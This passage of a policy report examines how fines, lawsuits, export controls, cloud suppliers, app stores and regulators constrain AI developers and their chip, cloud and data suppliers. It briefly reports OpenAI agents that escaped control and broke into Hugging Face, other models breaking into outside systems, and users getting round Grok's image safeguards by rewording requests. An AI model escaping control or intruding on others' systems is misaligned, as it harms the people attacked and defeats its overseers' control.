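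For a fast-growing developer, the year of the fine makes a surprisingly big difference.

| Developer and year of fine | Previous year's revenue | Maximum EU fine | Chance of paying the maximum that would deter a $300 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | $4.59 billion | $138 million | Even certainty would not be enough |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $13 billion | $390 million | Above 77% |
| Anthropic, 2027 | About $50 billion | $1.5 billion | Above 20% |
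| OpenAI, 2027 | At least $27 billion | At least $800 million | Above 38%, or less if revenue is higher |

The 2025 revenues come from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* and Stan's (2026) *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. The 2026 estimates assume that each company's fourth-quarter revenue matches its third, and OpenAI's estimate leaves out its first quarter. A maximum fine in 2026 would have cost Anthropic less than a day's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Any EU fine for the summer's hacking incidents will almost certainly come in 2027 or later, when the limit is much higher.

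But regulators rarely impose the maximum. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for breaching the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, according to Anadolu's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices*. That was about 0.25% of Alphabet's annual revenue, while the law allows up to 10%. In 2023 Ireland fined Meta a record €1.2 billion for breaching data protection law. That was about 1% of Meta's revenue, out of a possible 4%. If the Commission fined OpenAI a quarter of the $800 million in the table, or $200 million, the $300 million shortcut would still be profitable.

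OpenAI might also treat a fine as one more expense. By Stan's account, it spent $34 billion in 2025, so a $390 million fine would have raised its spending by about 1%. A fine that is too low can even do harm. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) cites the environmental lawyer Faure's warning that small fines can have a "perverse learning effect" on polluters, presumably because polluters learn how cheap it is to break the law.

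### How likely a penalty is

There is no public record of a fine under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so any estimate of the probability of a penalty is largely guesswork. In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

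California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants the court to order safer practices, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total fine could depend far more on how the court counts violations than on the amount per violation. If the court counted only the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents, the company and its foundation would together owe about $400,000. If it counted every misleading statement to a customer, the total could be enormous. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson, calculated at only $1,250 for each misleading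 communication about its pelvic mesh implants.

Making a company give up its profits is a weak deterrent on its own. A company with a one-in-four chance of having to return $300 million would still keep $225 million on average. To deter it, the court would also have to impose a penalty of more than $900 million.

Developers can lower p by withholding evidence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The AI Act sensibly sets the same maximum fine for withholding information as for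 breaching the main duties. If the fine for withholding were much smaller, a guilty company would do better to withhold the information.

### Penalties so far

Developers and their parent companies have already paid or lost more than the penalties imposed under these laws. The table includes some cases that were not mainly about AI because they show how large penalties on technology companies tend to be and how quickly they tend to be imposed.

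| Penalty | Size | Speed | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's settlement with authors, 2026 | $1.5 billion, a third of its 2025 revenue | About two years from lawsuit to final approval | Permanent |
| Meta's settlement with Texas over facial recognition, 2024 | $1.4 billion, about 1% of a year's revenue | About two and a half years from lawsuit to settlement | Permanent |
| French fine on Google, partly for using news articles to train its Bard chatbot, 2024 | €250 million, less than 0.1% of a year's revenue | About a year after Bard's launch | Permanent, since Google did not contest the findings |
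| EU fine on Musk's platform X, 2025 | €120 million | About two years after the case opened | A court could cancel it |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, 2026 | A contract worth up to $200 million, and potentially billions in other sales | Three days after an ultimatum | Partly reversed in court |
| Export directive on two Anthropic models, 2026 | Sales of both models for 18 days | Within days of Fable 5's launch | The government lifted it, but lost sales may not return |
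| Irish regulator's request that X stop training AI on some personal data, 2026 | No fine, but X lost a source of training data | Weeks | X only suspended the practice |

The largest payments took years, while the American government's orders took days. Developers replace their models every few months, so a fine may arrive long after the model that caused it is gone. A fixed penalty also shrinks relative to revenue as a developer grows. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equalled a third of its 2025 revenue, but only eight days of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

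Anthropic has not disclosed what the export directive cost it. If the suspension reduced its sales by a tenth, the company lost about $230 million in 18 days, based on its second-quarter revenue. That would be about 230 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. Officials can also lift a suspension more easily than they can repay a fine after years of litigation, so a suspension is better suited to an emergency in which they are unsure of the facts.

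Musk's AI company has faced much slower action over its chatbot Grok, which let users make sexualised images of real people, including children. Grok's image tools became available to all users in December 2025, but Virginia and Oregon did not sue Musk's companies until 23 November 2026, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). The companies say they acted promptly to tighten the safeguards. On 3 December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) put the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, and the European Commission had still not concluded its own investigation. Regulators can take a year to act on plainly illegal images, so they may take longer to act on a disputed judgement about catastrophic risk.

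### What the formula leaves out

Developers often don't know what the law requires, but the formula assumes that a breach is clear. The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, so a company with a plausible reading of an unclear rule has a good chance of avoiding a fine. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies are careful to obey the letter of the AI Act because the fines are heavy, but are tempted to avoid its substance because its duties are expensive. Larger fines may therefore lead companies to spend more on better lawyers as well as on safer models. X left Grok out of all three of its annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, although Vergnolle argues that X had to include it.

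Executives also weigh their own gains and losses. Suppose a chief executive owns 1% of a developer and would receive a $20 million bonus for the early release. A $1.2 billion fine would reduce the value of those shares by about $12 million, so the executive would come out ahead even if the fine were certain. SB 53 fines only the company. New Mexico, however, has sued Musk personally over Grok, as well as his companies, alleging that they ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). Most executives would take a personal lawsuit very seriously, though even a large award might not trouble someone as rich as Musk.

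A company that will deal with the same regulator for years has reasons to cooperate beyond any single fine. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X in January 2026 and had not reached a decision by October. By then, X had met agreed targets for reviewing reports of illegal content and had changed its systems to keep pornography from under-18s, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. Ireland's data protection regulator likewise got X to suspend training on information that an AI agent had gathered about third parties, The Insider's *Ирландский регулятор заставил компанию Илона Маска перестать обучать ИИ* reports.

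Anthropic also made promises to get US restrictions on its Fable and Mythos models lifted in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. These promises could make later models safer, but a company that needs officials' goodwill may hesitate to criticise them.

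Some failures do not come from a calculation. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that its on-call staff weighed a fine against a profit when they let the hacking test continue on 27 June. A larger penalty could have helped only indirectly, by persuading managers to spend more on monitoring beforehand. Companies also sometimes give up a gain without being ordered to. In autumn 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it did not meet safety standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. Fear of another accident may have been enough to prompt that decision.

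The formula works worst for a catastrophe, because a court cannot collect more than a company has. If a shortcut by Anthropic created a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm would be $10 billion, but the expected payment from its roughly $131 billion in cash and short-term investments would be at most $1.3 billion. Shareholders would also lose the value of their shares, which could be far more than the cash, and this gives them a reason to be cautious.

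Penalising the shortcut itself avoids much of this problem, because officials don't have to wait for the disaster. If they had a 50% chance of catching and penalising a developer that saved $300 million by skipping its tests, a fine of just over $600 million would deter it. That is 600 times California's maximum for one violation, but less than 1% of the money Anthropic had on hand.

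## Whether chip makers, cloud companies and data contractors are held to account

In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay the American government $252 million over illegal exports. Few people outside the industry have heard of the company, so being unknown to the public does not protect a supplier from regulators. Grant and Keohane's prediction about anonymous firms was mainly about customers and reputation, where it holds up better.

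| Supplier | Who can judge it | What they can learn | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip companies | Export officials and prosecutors | Sales records, site inspections, and the contents of chips that outsiders take apart | Fine the company, prosecute individuals or stop exports |
| Cloud companies | Export officials, staff, journalists and people living near data centres | Who rents the computing, what insiders leak, and what a new building will consume | Restrict chip supplies, protest or block construction |
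| Data contractors | Workers, courts and the developers that hire them | Workers' own experience and news of leaks | Sue for damages or end contracts |

### Export licences for chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who may export advanced chips and the machines that make them. Whether a company needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going and who will use it. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that generally can't receive American technology without a licence.

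Applied Materials sent partly built equipment to its South Korean subsidiary, finished it there and shipped it to SMIC, a Chinese chip maker on the Entity List. Applied Materials apparently believed that finishing the equipment in Korea made it non-American. BIS disagreed. According to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*, BIS required two internal audits in addition to a payment, and will ban the company from exporting for three years if it fails to pay or to complete the audits.

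The maximum fine is twice the value of the illegal sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Applied Materials paid the maximum, about $252 million, for shipping about $126 million of goods. Unlike SB 53's fixed limit, this limit rises with the value of the sale. If a company keeps half the sale price as profit, a fine of twice the price deters it if the chance of being fined is more than one in four.

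Peters (2026), the official in charge of export enforcement, told Congress that these penalties are still too small. He compared them with the fines for illegal arms exports, which can reach about $1.2 million per transaction, but that is higher than the limit here only for sales below about $600,000. For large shipments of AI chips, his complaint that smugglers outnumber his staff is more convincing. His office had a budget of $87 million in the 2025 financial year. Even so, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024, according to its *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*.

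Outsiders can sometimes check chip companies without their help, because a chip is a physical object. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made chip inside. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, the Chinese design company that had ordered a matching chip. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reported that TSMC might be fined $1 billion or more, but no settlement seems to have become public since. Researchers have also found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Nvidia chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

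### Nvidia and its customers

American prosecutors have mostly pursued the people who resell chips. By November 2026 they had charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In the most prominent case, they accuse a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others of diverting servers with Nvidia chips to China. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

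The servers in that case, worth about $2.5 billion, allegedly went through a Bangkok company called OBON. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that officials think Nvidia should have noticed OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space needed to run them. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan is not a "red flag", and that owning servers can help a start-up raise money for the space. That may be true of some buyers, but a seller could easily ask to see a lease or a power contract before shipping billions of dollars of equipment.

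Officials have also investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began its investigation in 2024 and asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have announced no charges against it.

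Pressure on Nvidia grew sharply in November 2026, when news reports revealed a relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him on 23 November, three days after President Trump publicly urged it to, and Nvidia's shares rose by about 30% (IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*; International Business Times' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Brief Exit*). Investors were evidently more worried about losing Huang than about the export investigations.

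The scandal still had some effect on how Nvidia is governed. The company created a board committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and began looking for a new chief compliance officer. Prosecutors have subpoenaed it as a witness, not a target, and Huang answered questions from members of Congress on 1 December. He said Nvidia had obeyed the law and never knowingly supplied smugglers. One committee chairman accused him of "wilful blindness", according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling*. Fame brought Nvidia extra scrutiny because of its chief executive's private life, not because of a consumer boycott.

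### Export rules as a bargain

The government has also negotiated with Nvidia over what the company may sell. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let it sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds, up from the 15% officials had discussed in August, according to Evertiq's *Trump approves limited Nvidia H200 AI chip exports to China* (2025). The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) reports that on the same day the Justice Department announced it had exposed a ring smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

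In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such exports and began reviewing them case by case. A company could send China at most half as many of the chips as it shipped to American customers. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who used them remotely. The 25% payment was a tariff, which Nvidia owed when the chips passed through the United States on their way to China (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)).

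These conditions give officials more information than a simple ban would, but the tariff gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds. After selling $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in a quarter, Nvidia stopped shipping them in November without explaining why. American pressure may not have been decisive, because about 600,000 H200s were already in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China.

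Export controls also hold Nvidia to a narrow standard. They restrict which countries and companies get its chips, mainly to keep computing power from China. They don't limit how many chips Nvidia can sell to an American developer, even one with a terrible safety record.

### What cloud companies must know about their customers

Until November 2026 a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country. Senator Maria Cantwell, citing press reports, said that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models this way. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

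A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence.

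In practice, a supplier must ask the data centre who its customers are and who owns them. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking. If the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must resolve this warning sign before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A less famous provider such as CoreWeave has the same duties as Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle.

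The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, though Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). But the required questions are about ownership, and a cloud company does not have to ask whether its customer tests models properly.

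President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report very large training runs and cloud companies to report very large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the order showed that such reporting was workable, but that nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if a customer tried to deceive its cloud provider.

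### When Microsoft cut off a customer

A cloud company can refuse service over a customer's conduct even when no law requires it to. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two other publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing millions of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft staff had already been protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military, and it had dismissed two of them. Microsoft opened a review, found evidence for parts of the story and disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services that September, according to TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services*.

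The case shows that publicity can make a cloud company punish a powerful customer within weeks, and that the company may know little about what the customer is doing. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports that Microsoft's investigators, citing customer privacy, looked only at the company's own business records, not the military's files. Microsoft had hosted the system since 2022 but began this review only after journalists described the system. It has since promised stricter checks before it signs contracts with security agencies.

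A single cloud provider can't do much if its competitors will take the business. By May 2026, some of Israel's defence computing had moved to Amazon and Google, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*.

No cloud company is known to have cut off a frontier developer for neglecting safety, though cloud companies do turn developers away for commercial reasons. The Information (2026) reported in April that Microsoft and other providers were diverting scarce Nvidia chips to their own teams and their biggest customers, so that even well-funded AI start-ups struggled to get them.

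### Neighbours of data centres

People who live near a planned data centre can put pressure on the cloud company behind it, because they can see the building and learn how much electricity it will use. They only need to persuade local officials to refuse or delay a permit, not to prove that the data centre has harmed anyone. Opponents blocked or delayed dozens of projects in early 2026.

Local opposition to data centres is one of the few sanctions that works before a company acts. But a cloud company can satisfy its neighbours by paying for a new power line, or build somewhere else, without asking anything of the developers who rent its computers. Local governments could at least collect useful information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and how much power they use.

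### Data contractors and their workers

Data contractors best fit the prediction about anonymous firms. The public rarely knows who wrote or labelled a model's training data, and many of the workers are easily replaced freelancers. In 2023, *TIME* magazine reported that Kenyans had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. Their employer, a subcontractor called Sama, had already ended the contract by then.

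Between December 2024 and May 2025, former workers sued Scale AI and Surge AI in California, alleging that the companies had misclassified them as independent contractors and so underpaid them. Both companies rejected the claims. There is little sign that either company lost customers because of the suits.

Developers reacted much faster when their own secrets were at risk. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale, and within days Google was reportedly planning to move its work elsewhere because it did not want a competitor to learn what it was developing.

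Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had a similar experience in 2026 after hackers reached it through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely and other developers began reconsidering theirs, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*.

By late April, workers had filed at least seven class actions against Mercor, alleging that its data breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers. They also accuse Mercor of monitoring those computers, sharing the results with clients and using interviews to train AI. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

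Meta's pause was probably a more immediate threat to Mercor than the lawsuits, since a few developers buy most of this kind of work. Those developers could also use their buying power to demand decent pay or privacy for the workers. Nike eventually made similar demands of its contractors, but only after activists had made the factories notorious. Such a campaign would be harder to start for data workers, who often sign confidentiality agreements and may not know which developer they are working for.

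### Making safety a condition of computing

Some researchers want suppliers to police developers. Every frontier developer needs enormous computing power, and few companies can provide it, so being refused service would hurt a developer far more than most fines. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes one proposal in which cloud companies would protect the models on their machines, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers said about their work, and cut off any that broke the rules.

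Under the procedure in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a cloud company would verify the identity of any customer that wanted more than a set amount of computing and log that customer's use. It would refuse unverified customers and report suspicious activity, and regulators would inspect its records. The proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further, restricting the newest chips to developers that accept government oversight. These developers would have to announce large training runs in advance, describe their security and share their safety test results.

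The plan depends on training staying concentrated in large data centres, which governments can find from satellite images and electricity use. But Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that new methods may let a developer spread training across many smaller sites. Open-weight models are another gap, because people can download them and run them on computers that no large cloud company controls.

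Suppliers also have a limited view of what their customers are doing. They can measure how much computing a customer uses, but OpenAI's hacking test would have looked much like any other heavy workload from outside. To catch it, a cloud company would have needed to read its customer's data, which Microsoft refused to do even while investigating mass surveillance. Suppliers are better placed to enforce a simple condition, such as a valid certificate from an outside auditor, than to judge safety themselves.

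### Suppliers with a stake in growth

The strongest reason for doubt is that suppliers profit from the developers' growth. If Anthropic paid the $110 billion it has promised Amazon evenly over ten years, each month of suspended service could cost Amazon more than $900 million in revenue and lower the value of its Anthropic shares.

Amazon's behaviour in June 2026 complicates this objection. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised concerns about Claude Fable 5 with a senior official himself (Nolan, 2026). The export directive that followed disrupted Amazon's own cloud service as well as Anthropic's (The Next Web, 2026). A supplier with money at stake may therefore still report a danger, but Amazon left the decision to the government and did not cut off Anthropic's computing.

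Suppliers might also be too harsh. Google and Microsoft rent computing power to developers that compete with their own models, so either could use a minor safety problem as an excuse to hold back a rival. A public body should therefore decide when a developer loses access, and the supplier should only carry out that decision. The rule would also have to bind every large supplier, or a developer could switch to another, as the Israeli military did.

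Nvidia could start without a law. It signed the White House accord in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord's four layers are for companies "training and deploying frontier models". They therefore have little to do with selling chips, but Nvidia could apply them to its sales anyway. Its internal team could confirm that each large buyer has enough power and space for the chips, an outside auditor could check a sample of these sales, and its new board committee could receive the results.

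Nvidia could make a more ambitious promise to sell its newest chips only to developers that have hired the independent auditor the accord calls for. It would lose little at first, because most of its largest American customers have signed the accord. The promise would put more pressure on a developer that had not signed, or that later dismissed its auditor. It would have less effect on Google, which designs its own AI chips. Nvidia would also have to be willing to turn away a customer worth billions of dollars.

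## How the constraints vary between kinds of developer

Leading AI developers are all better known than most of their suppliers, but the public knows some much better than others. If Grant and Keohane are right about consumer brands and media firms, OpenAI should face more market and reputational pressure than Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses. Elon Musk's xAI should face as much as any developer, because its chatbot, Grok, is a consumer product built into the social network X, which is a media company.

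The table rates how well each mechanism constrained six kinds of developer in 2025 and 2026. A strong mechanism stopped a product or cost the company a great deal, or could easily have done either. A moderate one led to partial changes, and a weak one had little visible effect. The ratings are judgements, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Mechanism | Consumer brand: OpenAI | Business seller: Anthropic | Listed groups: Google, Meta, Microsoft | Founder-controlled: xAI | Chinese open-weight: DeepSeek, Zhipu | Small app firms |
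|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Moderate: a non-profit's committee can halt releases, but the board failed to remove Altman | Moderate: a trust elects most directors but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive | Moderate: Microsoft's board is independent, but founders hold most votes at Google and Meta | Weak: Musk controls the company | Weak: no board is known to have restrained managers | Weak: founders usually decide |
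| Supervisory | Moderate: the EU has questioned it but not fined it | Strong: an export order took two models offline, though under no published standard | Moderate: regulators fine them, but for a small share of revenue | Moderate: national blocks led to changes, but the main inquiries are unfinished | Strong in China, where public chatbots need approval; weak abroad | Moderate: regulators can fine or block an app if they notice it |
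| Fiscal | Weak: it kept its Pentagon work while setting limits | Moderate: the Pentagon excluded it, but other sales kept growing | Weak: most of their income comes from elsewhere | Weak: the Pentagon adopted Grok during a scandal | Moderate: state-backed funds have invested in Zhipu | Weak: few sell to governments |
| Legal | Moderate: many suits and some product changes, but no large award yet | Strong: it paid authors $1.5 billion | Moderate: large settlements, mostly over older products | Moderate: a Dutch court ordered changes, but most suits are unresolved | Weak: foreign judgments are hard to enforce in China | Moderate: suits can help ruin a firm but may pay victims little |
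| Market | Moderate: it needs investors' money, but they mostly reward growth | Moderate: a few customers matter greatly, but they care most about their own risks | Weak: other products cushion a failure in AI | Moderate: Apple forced changes, but advertisers and investors did little | Weak: people who download a free model have no payment to withdraw | Strong: losing an app store or an investor can end the business |
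| Peer | Moderate: Anthropic tested its models and published the faults | Moderate: a rival's disclosure prompted a search of its records | Weak: they exchange warnings but not penalties | Weak: it stayed outside the industry's main safety body | Weak: American rivals worry more about copying than about their safety | Weak: no similar body watches them |
| Public reputational | Moderate: criticism has led to promises and some disclosure | Moderate: it changed a draft bill after criticism but still dropped its pause promise | Moderate: press reports moved Microsoft, but Meta's safety grade is still low | Weak: outrage worked mainly through Apple and governments | Weak: low safety grades drew no visible response | Weak: the public rarely knows who owns them |

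### Consumer brands and business sellers

Consumer exposure clearly affects who sues. Families who blame a chatbot for a death sue the company whose app their relative used, and ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot. California also sued OpenAI over its escaped agents, although Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems too.

Anthropic nevertheless received the biggest payment demand, which came from authors who owned copyrights. It also received the fastest government orders, which came from the Pentagon, a customer, and the Commerce Department, which controlled exports. None of these depended on how well consumers knew Anthropic. Selling to businesses and governments protected it from some claimants but exposed it to others who could act faster.

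A company that depends on government contracts is vulnerable only if officials want to use their leverage. xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which relies on NASA and the Pentagon for a large share of its launch business. American officials could therefore put more financial pressure on Musk than on Anthropic. But on 12 January 2026, during the Grok scandal, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would put Grok on its own networks. Six weeks later he excluded Anthropic for insisting on two limits.

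### Companies with other income

Google, Meta and Microsoft earn most of their money from advertising, software and cloud computing, so they could survive an AI product failure that would ruin a start-up. Regulators also have more ways to put pressure on these larger companies, because officials already supervise their older products.

In early December 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to deal with scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. Some used AI to impersonate public figures. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's limit for providers of general-purpose models, but the case had been open since April 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*.

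The Commission gets companies to change more often than it fines them. It has reached 20 preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act but has fined only X and the Chinese retailers AliExpress and Temu, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. In the same week as the scam finding, it closed another case against Meta after the company promised, among other things, to make illegal content easier to report. A large company with a legal department can offer such concessions before it is fined. This may be good for users, but it means the size of past fines understates how much regulators influence these companies.

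### Sixteen days of Grok

xAI launched Grok's image-editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). Users could reply to a photo of a real person on X and ask Grok to put that person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result for everyone to see. Most of the victims were women and girls. By 5 January Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour.

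The company first blamed its users. X's safety team wrote on 4 January that it removed illegal material and suspended accounts, and Musk warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would be treated as if they had uploaded it. But The Star's *How AI 'deepfakes' became Elon Musk's latest scandal* (2026) reports that he also posted laughing emojis with a picture of a toaster in a bikini.

On 9 January, Grok's account on X began to refuse image requests from anyone who was not a paying subscriber. Lawmakers and victims called this "insulting" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). The criticism was fair, because free users could still edit photos with another button on X or in the separate Grok app, and anyone who wanted to keep making image requests through Grok's account now had to pay xAI.

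Governments reacted over the next few days. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. Britain's Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced his own on 14 January. Later that day, sixteen days after the launch, X promised to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, as Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026) reports.

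After the change, some users could still undress people in photos on 26 January, when the European Commission announced a formal inquiry in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Tabahriti reports in *L'autorité britannique de régulation des médias affirme que des inquiétudes persistent* that Reuters later found Grok would make sexualised images of people even when told that those people had not consented.

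### Apple's private threat

The best evidence of what made xAI act concerns Apple. On 9 January three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Apple told the senators in a letter on 30 January that it had found that both apps broke its rules and had demanded a plan to fix them. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". Apple then accepted a new version of X but rejected another version of Grok, warning that it might remove the app, before approving a later version. The public learned of this only when NBC News obtained the letter, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

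Several governments were pressing xAI in the same weeks, so it is hard to say which caused the announcements of 9 and 14 January. Apple's influence is easier to trace because it rejected particular versions of the app and approved another after xAI changed it. Apple didn't have to prove xAI had broken a law. It could inspect each update, and losing the App Store would have cut Grok off from new iPhone customers.

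Apple's threat is closest to market accountability because Apple could stop doing business with xAI, though it is neither a customer nor an investor. Apple had its own reasons to act, since it opposes laws that would open iPhones to rival app stores and argues that its own store is safer. The senators had no direct power over Grok, but they could embarrass Apple, which did. They wrote that leaving the apps in place would undermine Apple's safety argument, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026).

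Apple acted quickly but did not publish its threat, so other developers could not learn from it what Apple would tolerate. Apple also approved a version of Grok with restrictions that, NBC reported, users could sometimes get round by rewording their requests.

### Blocks, regulators and a Dutch court

National blocks also worked quickly. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January and restored access five days later, after xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February. None of these countries had to calculate a fine or collect it from an American company. But a block cuts off people who use a chatbot for ordinary purposes, and governments could use the same power to block a chatbot because they dislike its politics.

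Ofcom had less legal authority over xAI than its early action suggested. On 3 February it determined that xAI was outside its investigation's jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Britain's Online Safety Act covers what users share on X, but it does not fully cover images that a separate chatbot makes for one person. Even so, after Ofcom contacted it, xAI stopped the standalone service from making images of real people in bikinis and similar clothing. Ofcom says xAI later blocked British users from making pornography with Grok and from having sexually explicit conversations with its companion chatbots. xAI may have cooperated because Ofcom was still investigating X, which belongs to the same group. By October, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law.

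The Dutch group Offlimits, which works against online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were too slow, according to Jahangir (2026), *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*. It won on 26 March, 87 days after the launch. The Amsterdam court banned Grok from undressing people in photos without their consent if they live in the Netherlands. Grok does not check where the people in a photo live, so Offlimits (2026) reads the ruling as a worldwide ban on the feature. The court also barred X from offering Grok on its platform as long as people could misuse it this way, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

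This was the broadest order anyone had obtained, but the penalty was modest. Each of three companies would owe €100,000 for every day it disobeyed, up to €10 million. The combined maximum of €30 million was less than 0.2% of the $20 billion that xAI announced on 6 January it had raised from investors. In June, journalists still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok.

The European Commission took 28 days to open its inquiry and had not finished it 11 months after the launch. Meanwhile, the EU passed a ban on AI tools that undress people, which took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had not enforced the old one. But the ban should make the next case easier to prove, because it applies directly to the tool, while the Digital Services Act mainly requires a platform to assess and reduce risks.

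### Why advertisers and investors did so little

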